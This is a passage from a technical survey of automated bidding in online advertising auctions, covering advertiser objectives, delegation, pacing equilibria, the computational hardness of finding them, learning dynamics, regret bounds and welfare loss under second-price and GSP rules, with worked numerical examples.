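|---|---|---|
| Quasi-linear, no limits | 1 | 1 |
| Value maximiser, T = 1 | 3 | 1.75 |
| Value maximiser, T = 1, budget $12 | 1.5 | 1.17 |
| Quasi-linear, budget $6 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
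| Quasi-linear, must win at least two impressions | 1 | 1.17 |

The quasi-linear bidder with a $6 budget also lowers its bids, although it cares about profit. *Optimizing cluster-based randomized experiments under a monotonicity assumption* (2018) mentions, as a complication for reserve-price experiments, that a bidder with a budget may adjust its bids when reserves rise. Its bids could go up or down, because a reserve can price it out of cheap impressions and leave it more money for the rest. A profit maximiser might also bid less if it expected the exchange to use its bids to set future reserves.

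In another set of field experiments, advertisers instead raised their bids when the reserve went up, as Choi and Mela (2018) report in *Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets*. They explain this by a minimum number of impressions, which an advertiser might set so that its campaign reaches enough people. The last row of the table shows how this works. With no reserve, the bidder wins A and B by bidding their true values. With a reserve of $7, it has to bid more than B is worth to win a second impression. The later journal version, *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions*, also found evidence of such a minimum in an experiment at one major publisher.

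Both results can be true, since different advertisers may have different limits. Together they are strong evidence that limits of some kind affect bids. But neither result shows what an advertiser wants once it has met its limits, so it matters why advertisers have them.

### Delegation inside firms

Advertisers may maximise value instead of profit because the people who bid are often spending someone else's money. *Truthfulness with Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Fadaei and Bichler, 2016) describes this in auctions for radio spectrum. A multinational telecom company gives its national subsidiary an allowance for each package of licences. The subsidiary has no use for leftover money, so it treats the allowance like a sunk cost and tries to win the most valuable package it can.

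The parent company would prefer profit, but it may not know enough to instruct its managers to maximise it. In *A Principal-Agent Model of Bidding Firms in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Paulsen and Bichler, 2016), a board wants profit and relies on managers who know what the licences are worth. The managers don't pay for the licences, and winning valuable ones strengthens their position in the company, so they have little reason to reveal the true values. Outside advice may not help much, since analysts' revenue estimates before one US spectrum auction ranged from $10 billion to $30 billion. The board therefore sets a budget, and a manager who exceeds it can expect to be fired.

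This can be expensive for the firm. Suppose two firms compete for two licences, and each firm would earn $6 million from one licence or $8 million from both. The boards would like each firm to win one licence at a low price. In the model, each manager bids only for the pair, even at the risk of winning nothing. If their budgets allow, the managers push the price of the pair up towards $8 million, which leaves the winning firm almost no profit.

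The journal version, *A principal-agent model of bidding firms in multi-unit auctions* (Bichler and Paulsen, 2018), shows that in first-price package auctions, budgets alone cannot generally align the manager with the board, even if the board knows all the values. Alignment is easier in ascending auctions, which have a second-price payment rule, because the board can set the budget for the pair of licences to zero, provided it knows that splitting them is the efficient outcome.

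*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* applies the delegation argument to advertising. Advertisers rely on demand-side platforms, firms that bid on their behalf within milliseconds. A platform may want to spend as much of its client's money as possible, so the client sets a budget and judges the platform by its return on investment.

The article assumes that the bidding firm maximises the expected ratio of profit to cost, rather than value subject to a minimum return. In a second-price auction, an impression adds to the expected ratio whenever it costs less than it is worth, so a firm with this goal would bid its true value and would not respond to reserves. Delegation can explain why advertisers use budgets and returns, but the AdX result fits a minimum return better than it fits the profit-to-cost goal.

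The comparison with spectrum is also limited because a telecom company rarely buys spectrum and its board may never learn what the licences were worth, whereas an advertiser gets new results every day and can change its instructions. Delegation should therefore cause fewer problems in advertising if those results show what the ads achieved, but they often don't show this.

### Values that are hard to put in dollars

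To bid for profit, an advertiser has to know what a click or a sale is worth in dollars. Aggarwal and colleagues note that this can be difficult, and that aiming for more clicks or sales avoids the problem. It is difficult partly because a new customer may come back for years, and partly because some of the sales that a platform credits to an ad may have happened anyway. If half of them would have, an advertiser that pays $20 for each recorded sale is paying $40 for each sale the ad caused.

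Wilbur (2023), in *Revealed Preference and Welfare Considerations in Online Advertising Markets*, argues that most advertisers' choices do not reveal their preferences, both for this reason and because of badly aligned incentives and uncertainty about which advertising opportunities are available. Wilbur makes an exception for some advertisers, particularly those that pursue measurable results and buy their own ads.

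An advertiser that sets a target of $20 a sale may have worked it out from its profit margin, copied last year's figure or guessed. Even complete records of advertisers' settings would not show which. This weakens both the case that advertisers maximise value under limits and the case that they maximise profit.

### Distrust of the platform

Mehta and Perlroth (2023) show in *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world* that an advertiser that knows its values and cares only about profit may still choose a target when it thinks the platform might change the auction after seeing its bid.

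The model has four stages. The platform announces a second-price auction with a reserve price. The advertiser then submits either a marginal bid, the most it will pay for any one sale, or a target, the most it will pay per sale on average. Next, the platform may change the reserve price. Finally, the auctions run, and if the advertiser chose a target, the platform's agent buys as many sales as the target allows.

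Suppose a single advertiser earns $20 from each sale before advertising costs. It can buy up to 100 sales, and the publishers' minimum prices for them are spread evenly between $0 and $20.

If the advertiser submits a marginal bid of $20, the platform can raise the reserve to $20 and take all the profit. The platform earns most by setting the reserve equal to the bid, whatever the bid is, so the advertiser in effect faces a first-price auction and should bid less than its value. Its best marginal bid is $10, which buys 50 sales at $10 each, for a profit of $500.

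If the advertiser submits $10 as a target instead, the platform earns $10 times the number of sales. A reserve would make the cheap sales more expensive, so the agent could afford fewer of the others. The platform therefore does best with no reserve. The agent raises its bid to $20 and buys all 100 sales at an average of $10, and the advertiser's profit is $1,000. The advertiser would earn the same from a marginal bid of $20 if it could trust the platform to keep the reserve at zero.

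The platform also gains, because the advertiser's spending rises from $500 to $1,000. Mehta and Perlroth prove that the platform gains when there is one advertiser and prices meet a fairly mild condition. They also give an example where prices don't meet that condition and the platform earns more from marginal bids if the advertiser's value is high enough.

They prove that, with competing bidders, the advertiser still prefers a target if the platform can set a separate reserve for each bidder and impression, and if rivals never bid above their values. They compare a marginal bid of b with a target of b. Given the target, the platform could recreate the outcome of the marginal bid by setting the reserve at b. It will choose something else only if that brings in at least as much revenue, and they show that the revenue from this advertiser cannot fall either. The advertiser pays b per sale on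 average in both cases, so it gets at least as many sales and at least as much profit.

The result depends only on what the advertiser believes, so even an honest platform may benefit from offering targets to sceptical advertisers. There is some reason to think advertisers are sceptical. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* describes complaints that price floors in second-price auctions were opaque and open to manipulation. The article adds that this concern does not arise in first-price auctions, which major exchanges now use.

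Mehta and Perlroth, who both work at Google, offer a theory of why advertisers might choose targets but no data on why they do. They note that audits and repeated dealings can make a platform's promises more believable, but their model includes neither. The argument also holds only if the platform runs the bidding agent, because an outside firm would have no reason to care about the platform's revenue.

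### Profit maximisers with crude tools

In this model, the advertiser wants profit and uses a value-maximising agent as a tool. It adjusts the target until the agent does roughly what the advertiser wants, so the target need not equal the value of a sale. In the example, the advertiser sets a target of $10 for sales worth $20 each. Its 100 sales therefore contribute $1,000 to liquid welfare, which is calculated from the target, although they are worth $2,000 to the advertiser.

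A target also goes out of date when prices change, whereas a marginal bid does not. In the first section's example, three batches of ten sales cost $100, $250 and $350, and each sale is worth $20. A target of $20 brings a profit of only $50, because the agent also buys the unprofitable second batch, while a target of $10 makes it stop after the first, for a profit of $100. If the price of the first batch then falls to $50 and the target stays at $10, the agent is $50 under its target and can buy a third of the second batch, at $25 a sale. Profit is about $133, when it could have been $150. A marginal bid of $20 would have bought only the first batch at either price.

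Aggarwal and colleagues cover both views with one objective, value minus λ times payment. A value maximiser has λ = 0 and a quasi-linear bidder has λ = 1. With only a budget constraint, the bid is

b = v / (λ + α_B).

When the budget is tight, λ has no effect on the bid because the dual price α_B changes to offset it. This is why the two bidders with a $6 budget made the same bids in the previous section. It is also why we can't use data from campaigns that run out of money to tell whether advertisers maximise value or profit.

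A strict return target can also make bidders who care about price behave like value maximisers. In GSP auctions, a pure value maximiser has no reason to lie, and *Mechanism Design for Value Maximizers* (2016) examines when the same is true of bidders who also care what they pay. A bidder that insists on a profit at least equal to its spend pays at most half of what each click is worth, so dropping to a lower slot cannot help it unless that slot brings more than half as many clicks. In 80% of auctions in data from Yahoo, no bidder could have gained by lying if every bidder had required such a return, with the other bids held fixed. This result does not show how many advertisers demand a return that high.

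Some empirical researchers still assume that advertisers maximise profit. Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili (2026) make this assumption in *Auctions Meet Bandits* to estimate advertisers' values from their bids in an Asian app store. The store sells one sponsored slot for each keyword by a second-price rule. Their results stay similar when they cap each advertiser's daily spending at the highest level in the data, but this check doesn't cover return targets. If an advertiser's agent bids above value until its return falls to the target, their method would overestimate that value.

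Records of how advertisers revise their targets would be a better test. A profit maximiser should change its target when prices change, as in the example with the three batches, while a marketing team with a fixed spending rule would keep the same target. Such evidence is scarce in public, even from 2025 and 2026, and software may soon make it harder to interpret. PPC Land's *X Ads MCP gives AI agents write access to live campaigns* reports that the social network X lets AI agents, including Grok and Claude Code, manage ad campaigns directly. A similar connection that Google released in October 2025 could only read data. An agent that can change a campaign could update the campaign's target every time prices move, if the advertiser tells it to pursue profit.

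## Do automated bidders settle into a stable outcome?

The 2019 theorem treats rivals' bids as fixed, but many rivals are agents that keep adjusting too. When one agent raises its multiplier, others pay more for the impressions they win, so they may have to lower their own multipliers to stay within their limits. This changes the prices the first agent faces, so its multiplier may no longer be right.

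Bidding agents can stop adjusting their multipliers only when each agent's multiplier is right given the others'. Such a set of multipliers always exists, but no known method finds one efficiently in every market, and agents that follow standard rules can keep adjusting around it without reaching it. They settle in some markets, mainly those where many similar advertisers compete for each impression.

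### What counts as an equilibrium

*Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Li and Tang, 2022) gives the usual definition of equilibrium for value maximisers with ROI constraints. It rescales each agent's values so that T = 1, then defines an auto-bidding equilibrium as one multiplier for each agent and a division of each impression among the agents that tie for it. *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues, 2017) had already defined the second-price pacing equilibrium, the counterpart for quasi-linear bidders with budgets.

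Both definitions require that only the highest bidders receive an impression, that they pay the second-highest bid, and that every impression with a positive bid is sold, but their other conditions differ.

| | Auto-bidding equilibrium | Second-price pacing equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Bidders | Value maximisers with T = 1 | Quasi-linear bidders with budgets |
| Possible multipliers | From 1 up to a very high cap | Above 0 and up to 1 |
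| Limit | Spend is at most the value won | Spend is at most the budget |
| If spend is below the limit | The multiplier is at the cap | The multiplier is 1 |

The last row rules out agents that bid low for no reason. A value maximiser has to keep raising its multiplier until it uses up its room or reaches the cap, and a quasi-linear bidder with money left over should bid its true values.

### Why ties have to be split

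Suppose two quasi-linear bidders each have a budget of $3 and value the only impression for sale at $10. If one wins the whole impression, the other spends nothing and so must bid its full value of $10. The winner would then have to pay $10, which exceeds its budget. The only equilibrium is for both to use a multiplier of 0.6, bid $6 and each take half of the impression for $3. In practice, half an impression means half of a stream of similar ones.

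Li and Tang give an example for ROI constraints. Agent A values each of two impressions at $1, and agent B values only the second one, at $3. A gets the first impression free, so it can pay up to $1 more than its value for the second. If B wins all of the second impression, A still has that $1 to spend, so its multiplier must be at the cap, and B breaks its limit by paying far more than $3. If A wins all of it, A breaks its own limit by paying at least $3 for a total value of $2.

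Splitting the second impression solves the problem. A uses a multiplier of 3 and B uses a multiplier of 1, so both bid $3 for it and each gets half. A pays $1.50 for a total value of $1.50, and B pays $1.50 for half of an impression worth $3 to B.

This outcome is a little weaker than an ordinary equilibrium, because B could win the whole impression for $3 by bidding slightly more. Li and Tang argue that B would not do so if the auctions were repeated. A would keep moving its bid slightly above and below $3, winning about half the time, so B would risk paying more than $3 if it bid higher. Budget equilibria don't have this weakness if the rule for splitting ties is flexible.

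The 2019 paper avoided ties by assuming that values vary smoothly enough that exact ties have no weight. Li and Tang regard its existence proof as incomplete, partly because it doesn't ensure that the auctions allocate every impression in full. Conitzer and colleagues proved that a budget equilibrium exists in every market, including those with a fixed list of impressions. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, that proof smooths the auction and then gradually removes the smoothing.

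Li and Tang use the same approach for ROI constraints. In their smoothed auction, bidders within a small distance of the highest bid share the impression, so a small change in a multiplier causes only a small change in each bidder's share. They also replace the strict return target with a steep penalty for violating it. Standard theorems guarantee an equilibrium in each smoothed auction. As the distance shrinks to zero, some sequence of these equilibria converges to an equilibrium of the original auction, which includes the shares that tied bidders receive.

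### Several equilibria in one market

There can be more than one equilibrium. Suppose agent A values two impressions at $2 and $1, agent B values them at $1 and $2, and both have T = 1. If both use a multiplier of 2, each wins the impression it values more and pays $2 for it. But if A uses a multiplier of 3 and B uses a multiplier of 1, A wins both impressions and pays $3 for a total value of $3. B wins nothing, and would have to pay $3 to win the impression it values at $2. This is also an equilibrium, as is the same outcome with the roles reversed.

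In simulated markets with ROI constraints, Li and Tang often found large gaps between an advertiser's best and worst equilibrium. It was fairly common for an advertiser to win nothing in one equilibrium and a significant amount in another. The gaps seemed to shrink when more bidders competed. Conitzer and colleagues very rarely found more than one equilibrium in their random markets with budgets, although they also constructed examples in which the equilibria differed greatly. These results don't contradict each other, because the simulations used different constraints and markets, but they don't establish how common the problem is on real platforms.

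A platform might want to steer its agents towards the best equilibrium. Conitzer and colleagues proved that finding the budget equilibrium with the highest welfare or revenue is NP-hard, so most computer scientists would expect that no efficient method exists. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) proved a stronger result for ROI constraints in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria*. Every equilibrium reaches at least half of the best possible liquid welfare, so any equilibrium is within a factor of 2 of the best one, but guaranteeing any constant factor below 2 is NP-hard. In the markets they constructed, finding an equilibrium is easy, and the only difficulty is finding a good one.

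### Why an equilibrium is hard to find

In other markets, finding any equilibrium is computationally hard. If automated bidders reliably reached an equilibrium within a reasonable number of adjustments, a computer could find it by simulating them. So if no computer can find equilibria efficiently in every market, no efficient adjustment rule can reach them in every market.

The hardness results concern PPAD, a class of problems in which a solution is certain to exist but may be hard to find. The standard example is an enormous network of separate one-way paths. The task is to find the end of any path, given the start of one. An end must exist, but following the path to it could take too long for any computer. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient method for solving it could be used to solve every problem in the class efficiently, including finding an equilibrium of a two-player game. Most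 researchers believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

Xi Chen, Kroer and Kumar showed in *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* that finding an approximate budget equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Their result allowed only very small errors, which shrink as the market grows. Afiouni and Kroer report that Chen and Yuhao Li extended it to errors of a constant size in 2025.

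Li and Tang proved that ROI constraints lead to the same difficulty, even with errors of a constant size. Their proof builds a logic circuit out of bidding agents. In a simplified version of one gate, with the amounts scaled up, agent U has T = 1 and always wins three impressions, each worth $14 to it. A different rival sets the price of each impression, which is $6 if that rival's multiplier is 2 and $12 if it is 4. U can also bid on two more impressions, worth $21 and $10.50 to it, each with a reserve price of $42.

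If all three rivals have a multiplier of 2, U pays $18 for a value of $42 and has $24 of room. It uses $21 to buy the fourth impression for $42 and the other $3 to buy a small part of the fifth, which requires a multiplier of 4. But if one rival has a multiplier of 4, U pays $24 for the first three impressions and has only $18 of room. It can afford only part of the fourth impression, so its multiplier stays at 2.

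U's multiplier is therefore high when all three inputs are low, and low when any input is high, so U acts as a logic gate. U's bid can in turn set the price for other agents. With enough of these gates, a market can represent any logic circuit, including circuits with loops in which every gate depends on all the others. The market is in equilibrium when every gate's output is consistent with its inputs. The construction relies on the second-price rule because one agent's bid must determine what another pays.

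Exact equilibria can be harder still to find. Huang, Liu and Yan (2026), in *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria*, note that finding exact budget equilibria is also PPAD-complete. With ROI constraints, however, the multipliers in an equilibrium may all have to be irrational. Huang, Liu and Yan proved that finding such an equilibrium exactly is complete for a class called FIXP, which also contains the problem of finding exact equilibria in three-player games. This is mostly of theoretical interest, because a good approximation would be enough for a platform.

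Approximation does not help much in GSP auctions where each advertiser promotes several products. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies these auctions, which are common on shopping sites. An advertiser's own products don't raise each other's prices, so if one advertiser bids $12 and $10 for two products and its nearest rival bids $8, it pays $8 a click for each. Equilibria exist in this setting with ROI constraints, and *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (Hansen, Li and Nie, 2026) proves that they also exist with budget constraints.

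Finding an approximate equilibrium is also PPAD-hard for every error below 100%. With budgets, the problem remains hard even if agents may lower their bids while leaving 99% of their money unspent. It is also hard within a single auction, and even when every product is displayed and receives the same number of clicks.

Equilibria are easier to compute in small markets. For this kind of GSP auction, *GSP Autobidding Equilibria with Few Advertisers or Slots* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives polynomial-time algorithms for computing exact equilibria when either the number of advertisers or the number of slots is fixed. Members of the same team had already done this for second-price auctions with budgets and few buyers or few goods. These polynomial bounds do not guarantee practical running times. With n advertisers, the bound for GSP is roughly the number of products raised to the power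 n³, so three advertisers give an exponent of 27 or more.

### When bidders choose their multipliers freely

In the equilibria above, an agent's limits largely determine its multiplier. In *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies*, Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian (2026) instead let quasi-linear bidders without budgets choose whichever multiplier earns them the most profit. They found that first-price auctions may then have no equilibrium without randomisation, even with two bidders and two items.

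For example, suppose A values two impressions at $10 each, and B values only the second, at $8. Under first-price rules, A pays its own bid for both impressions, so raising its bid to win the second also makes the first more expensive. As long as B bids less than $5, A earns the most by outbidding B and winning both. B responds by bidding a little more. Once B's bid reaches $5, A earns more by giving up the second impression and winning the first for almost nothing. B can then lower its bid to almost nothing too, and A outbids B again to win both.

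Deciding whether such a market has an equilibrium is NP-complete in general. These results do not carry over directly to second-price auctions, where a quasi-linear bidder without limits can bid its true values. First-price auctions with budgets have a unique pacing equilibrium that is easy to compute, but in that case the budgets determine the multipliers.

### How a single agent learns its multiplier

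Agents on real platforms don't calculate equilibria but correct their multipliers as they go. For a quasi-linear bidder with a budget B for m auctions, the standard rule works like the one for AI computing time: the agent bids v/(1 + μ), starting from μ = 0. After auction j, in which it pays pⱼ (zero if it loses), it sets

μⱼ₊₁ = max(0, μⱼ + η · (pⱼ − B/m)).

B/m is the planned spend per auction, and η is a small step size.

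Suppose the budget is $1,000 for 10,000 auctions, or 10 cents an auction, and η = 0.01. If the agent wins an impression for 60 cents, μ rises by 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005. Each time it loses, μ falls by 0.001. One win and five losses therefore leave μ unchanged and the agent exactly on budget.

Researchers measure such rules by their regret, the best result the agent could have achieved in hindsight minus its actual result. Aggarwal and colleagues report that with a step size of about 1/√m, this rule's regret grows no faster than √m when each auction's value and price come independently from the same unknown distribution. Ignoring constants, this is a loss of about 100 impressions out of 10,000 (1%), or about 1,000 out of a million (0.1%). The step size is a compromise, since large steps make μ jump after every purchase and small steps take too long to correct a bad starting value.

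A similar rule works for value maximisers with a return target. Its dual price rises when the agent pays more than T times the value it wins. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a version for agents with both kinds of limit. This version also has regret of order √m, but it can miss the return target by an amount that grows slightly faster than √m. A refined version always keeps to both limits.

The guarantee is much weaker if prices can follow any pattern. If an agent plans to spend 10 cents an auction and values no impression at more than $1, the budget rule ensures only about a tenth of the best result in hindsight. Rivals that learn fit neither case, because they react to the agent instead of following a fixed distribution, but they aren't trying to harm it.

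### Three agents in a loop

Paes Leme and colleagues showed in 2024 that agents with simple learning rules can fail to settle even in a market with only three agents and three types of impression. The table gives rounded values from their example, scaled up to whole dollars.

| Impression | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $2 | $0 | $1 |
| Y | $1 | $2 | $0 |
| Z | $0 | $1 | $2 |

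With T = 1, the market has an equilibrium in which all three multipliers are 2. Each agent wins the impression it values at $2 and pays the bid of the agent that values it at $1. For instance, agent 1 bids $4 for X and pays agent 3's bid of $2.

If agent 1's multiplier rises to 2.3, agent 2 has to pay $2.30 for Y, which is worth only $2 to it, so it lowers its multiplier. This makes Z cheaper for agent 3, which raises its multiplier. X then becomes more expensive for agent 1, which lowers its multiplier, and the same changes repeat in the opposite direction. If each agent adjusts its multiplier in proportion to the gap between its value and its spend, small deviations from 2 grow with each round until the agents start to take impressions from each other. In the original example, where the values vary around these amounts, the multipliers end up in a stable cycle.

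With two agents, the same kind of interaction tends to reinforce an early lead instead. In the earlier example with values of $2 and $1, a higher multiplier for A raises the price B pays. B then lowers its multiplier, which makes A's purchases cheaper and lets A bid even higher. Paes Leme and colleagues found markets with two stable equilibria, where the starting multipliers determine which one the agents reach.

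Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) showed in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* that value maximisers with return targets can also behave chaotically. Unlike in a regular cycle, a tiny difference in the starting multipliers grows exponentially, which makes long-term forecasts practically impossible. They combined small groups of agents into a market that imitates Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for chaotic behaviour. One group, for example, keeps an agent's multiplier close to 3 minus another agent's multiplier. They checked numerically that nearby starting points drift apart, and found that the conditions behind an earlier computer-assisted proof of chaos in the circuit still hold.

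No platform is likely to resemble this elaborately constructed market. The same paper also finds chaos with only two agents and two items when agents adjust in separate steps, but only if the steps are large, so a platform can avoid this by using smaller steps. Smaller steps would not fix the problem in the constructed market, which occurs even when the multipliers change continuously.

### Why fluctuating multipliers are costly

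Instability can hurt advertisers because each agent's results often don't average out over time. *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (Yang, Kumar and Kroer, 2026) shows why. Suppose a value maximiser with a budget faces ten impressions every day, each with a value of 1, at prices of $1, $2 and so on up to $10. If its multiplier is 8 on the first day and 2 on the second, it buys eight impressions for $36 and then two for $3, a total of ten for $39. With a multiplier of 5 on both days, it would have bought ten for $30 and could have spent $6 of the savings on another.

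Their general result is a lower bound on regret. Let μₜ be the agent's dual price in auction t, μ̄ its average over all auctions, and μ* the best fixed dual price in hindsight. For an agent with a budget,

regret ≥ (σ/2) · Σₜ (μₜ − μ̄)² + μ* · (unspent budget) − Δ,

where Δ is at most the highest possible value of one impression. The number σ is larger when a small change in the dual price always changes what the agent buys. If σ were zero, the dual price could move without affecting any purchase, and fluctuations would cost nothing. The bound works in one direction only. A multiplier that swings widely implies high regret when σ is above zero, but a steady multiplier can still be the wrong one.

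When agents cycle, the sum in this formula grows in proportion to the number of auctions, and so does the regret. Yang and colleagues confirmed this in simulations of the three-agent market, with both budgets and return targets, using two common families of learning rules, including the standard one above. Every agent's regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions, even with the step size of order 1/√m that works well for a single agent in a stable environment.

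They then proved that no efficient rule can avoid this in general. Suppose n bidders compete in T second-price auctions, where T is a polynomial in n, and the values for each impression come from the same distribution. For any ε between 0 and 1 and any efficient method of choosing the multipliers, there is a market in which at least one bidder either has an expected regret of more than T/(C·nᵋ) or exceeds its limit by more than that amount, where C is a constant. This rules out a √T guarantee for every bidder, and any other guarantee under which the average loss per auction shrinks as a power of T. The theorem assumes that PPAD-hard problems have no efficient randomised algorithms.

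The proof combines the regret bound with the difficulty of finding equilibria. If every bidder had low regret and stayed within its limits, the bound would keep all the multipliers almost constant. A computer could then read an approximate equilibrium off the auction history. But finding one is PPAD-hard, so no efficient method can produce such a history in every market. The bound requires σ > 0, so Yang and colleagues add a small share of impressions with smoothly varying values to each hard market.

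The result holds even if the platform runs all the agents itself and coordinates them. It applies only when T is polynomial in n because, with exponentially many auctions, the agents could use the early ones to find an equilibrium by trial and error and then stick to it.

In repeated games without budgets or return targets, learning rules can give every player low regret, even though finding an equilibrium in these games is also PPAD-hard. One reason is that a player without such limits can secure low regret against any opponent, whereas a player with a budget can't, because money it spends now might have bought more in a later auction.

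The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that advertisers on any particular platform have high regret. It does mean that a platform cannot promise all of them a result close to their best in hindsight without knowing more about its market. Yang and colleagues suggest that platforms monitor how much multipliers fluctuate, as a directly observable sign of regret. (Total liquid welfare is less fragile, and some guarantees for it hold even if the agents never settle.)

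### Markets in which pacing converges

Balseiro and Gur proved in 2019 that budget agents using the standard rule converge to a unique equilibrium if their expected spending satisfies a condition called strong monotonicity. Roughly, when the dual prices are away from equilibrium, the resulting errors in spending must on the whole move them back toward it. Balseiro and Gur also showed that in large markets, no agent can gain much by switching to another rule. But strong monotonicity is a condition on all bidders at once, and Yang and colleagues point out that it fails in many markets.

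In November 2026, Afiouni and Kroer gave a condition that is easier to interpret, which they call own-spend dominance. A bidder's spending must respond more to a small percentage change in its own multiplier than to changes of the same size in all its rivals' multipliers combined.

When a rival raises its bids, a bidder pays more for the impressions it still wins, but it also loses some that it had won narrowly and no longer pays for them. The two effects on its spending partly cancel out. Afiouni and Kroer show that own-spend dominance holds exactly when the uncancelled part of the increase in spending from higher prices, summed over all rivals, is less than half of the bidder's spending.

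If a bidder spends $100 and wins every impression by a wide margin, a 1% increase in its rivals' bids makes it pay $1 more for the same impressions. Lowering its own bids by 1% saves nothing, because it still wins every impression at the same prices. It would have to cut its bids a lot to correct a small overspend, and that cut could then disrupt other bidders. The same is true in the three-agent loop, where each winner bids twice as much as the runner-up at equilibrium.

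When a bidder has many close rivals, even a small cut in its bid loses it some impressions and reduces its spending. In a model where click rates vary at random between impressions, Afiouni and Kroer proved that own-spend dominance holds if each type of impression has enough bidders with similar bids. The equilibrium is then unique. If all agents repeatedly switch to their best responses, the largest gap from equilibrium shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. A reduction of 20% a round would leave about a tenth of the gap after ten rounds. Gradual adjustment also converges, including a version of the standard rule that uses only the agent's own payments and takes smaller and smaller steps.

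They suggest this may explain why pacing seems to work in practice despite the hardness results. This is plausible, but they do not test it on data from a real platform. Their model also assumes stable market conditions and quasi-linear bidders with budgets, so it does not cover value maximisers with return targets. Aggarwal and colleagues mention a separate convergence condition for bidders with both budgets and return targets, but those bidders also maximise profit rather than value.

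In this model, whether a platform's agents settle depends on the number of comparable bidders for each type of impression, so the total number of advertisers is a poor predictor. An advertiser that dominates a niche and pays prices set by much weaker rivals could have an unstable multiplier even on a platform with thousands of other advertisers.

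## How much value is lost under second-price rules, and can the loss be reduced?

When every bidder is quasi-linear and has no budget limit, a second-price auction gives each impression to the advertiser who values it most, because everyone bids their true value. Value maximisers bid multiples of their values, and these multiples differ between bidders. A bidder with a high multiple can outbid one who values the impression more, so the market produces less total value than it could.

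Under second-price rules, automated bidding can lose half of the liquid welfare, but no more than that if agents never bid below their values. Platforms can reduce the loss if they can predict what impressions are worth to advertisers. When only two advertisers compete for each impression, choosing the winner partly at random also reduces it.

### How a cheap impression pays for an overpriced one

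Aggarwal and colleagues illustrate the loss with an example of two advertisers and two impressions. The table gives one version, in which both advertisers have T = 1 and no budget constraint.

| | Advertiser 1 | Advertiser 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of first impression | $0.11 | $1.00 |
| Value of second impression | $0.90 | $0 |

The best allocation gives the first impression to advertiser 2 and the second to advertiser 1, for a total value of $1.90. But suppose advertiser 1 has a multiplier of 11 and advertiser 2 has a multiplier of 1.005. Advertiser 1 then bids $1.21 for the first impression and beats advertiser 2's bid of $1.005. It gets the second impression free, since advertiser 2 bids nothing for it. Advertiser 1 pays $1.005 for impressions worth $1.01, which is within its limit. The total value is $1.01, or 53% of what was possible.

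Neither agent can do better on its own. Advertiser 1 already has both impressions, and advertiser 2 would have to pay $1.21 for an impression worth $1. Advertiser 1 overpays by 89.5 cents for the first impression, but the 90 cents it saves on the second covers this. Each agent is following the strategy from the 2019 theorem.

The efficient allocation would not last. If advertiser 2 held the first impression, advertiser 1 could spend 90 cents more and still meet its target, so its agent would keep raising its multiplier. Once advertiser 1's bid for the first impression passed $1, advertiser 2 could no longer afford to keep it. A platform therefore can't avoid the loss in this market by steering the agents to a better equilibrium.

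In the general example, advertiser 1 has values ε + ε² and 1 − ε, and advertiser 2 has values 1 and 0. The table uses ε = 0.1. The total value is 1 + ε², but the best possible total is 2 − ε, so the ratio of the best total to the actual one approaches 2 as ε approaches 0.

The platform earns $1.005 from the inefficient outcome, but would have earned $0.11 if both advertisers had bid their true values. It may therefore have little short-term reason to fix the problem.

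### Why the loss cannot exceed half

Anagnostides and colleagues give a short proof for ROI constraints. We can rescale the values so that every agent has T = 1, which makes liquid welfare equal to total value. W is the total value in equilibrium, and OPT is the highest total value possible. An impression is misplaced if the advertiser who values it most does not win all of it.

The market loses value only on misplaced impressions, so OPT − W is at most the sum of the highest values that anyone has for them. The advertiser with the highest value bids at least that value, so whoever wins a misplaced impression pays at least that much. Finally, no agent spends more than the value it wins, so total spend is at most W. Together, these steps give

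OPT − W ≤ highest values of misplaced impressions ≤ spend on misplaced impressions ≤ total spend ≤ W,

and therefore OPT ≤ 2W. In the example, the first impression is misplaced. Its highest value is $1, its price is $1.005 and W is $1.01, so the inequalities have almost no slack.

The argument needs one more step to handle budgets, because an agent with a tight budget may bid less than its target would allow. An agent that spends its whole budget already contributes as much to liquid welfare as it could under any allocation, so it causes no loss. Every agent with budget left bids at least T times its value, so the argument above applies to it. The original proof by Aggarwal and colleagues covers any number of such constraints.

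Anagnostides and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a market has any equilibrium whose value exceeds half of the optimum by a fixed margin, so it may be impossible to tell in practice. Their proof uses markets built from many copies of the conflict between the two advertisers above. In each copy, the price of the first advertiser's cheap purchase depends on other agents' multipliers, which encode a logic puzzle. Better solutions to the puzzle leave fewer agents with savings to waste.

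### What happens if agents bid below value

The proof assumes that every agent bids at least its value. This is reasonable in a second-price auction for an agent with only a return target. If such an agent raises a bid below its value up to its value, it can only gain impressions that cost no more than they are worth. The higher bid is therefore at least as good whatever the rivals do, so economists call the lower bid dominated.

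Without the assumption, nearly all the value can be lost. Suppose A values the only impression at $1 and B values it at 1 cent. If B bids $2 and A bids nothing, B wins the impression for free. A can't gain by outbidding B, because it would have to pay $2 for something worth $1. This outcome loses 99% of the value, and lowering B's value brings the loss arbitrarily close to 100%. *Efficiency of the Generalized Second-Price Auction for Value Maximizers* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) notes that VCG's guarantee also depends on ruling out dominated bids.

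### Several ad slots

Under that assumption, the ratio under VCG is also 2. For GSP, Deng and colleagues found that the loss has no limit, while *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* proved a bound of 2 in February 2026. Both results are correct because they make different assumptions about which bids the agents can place.

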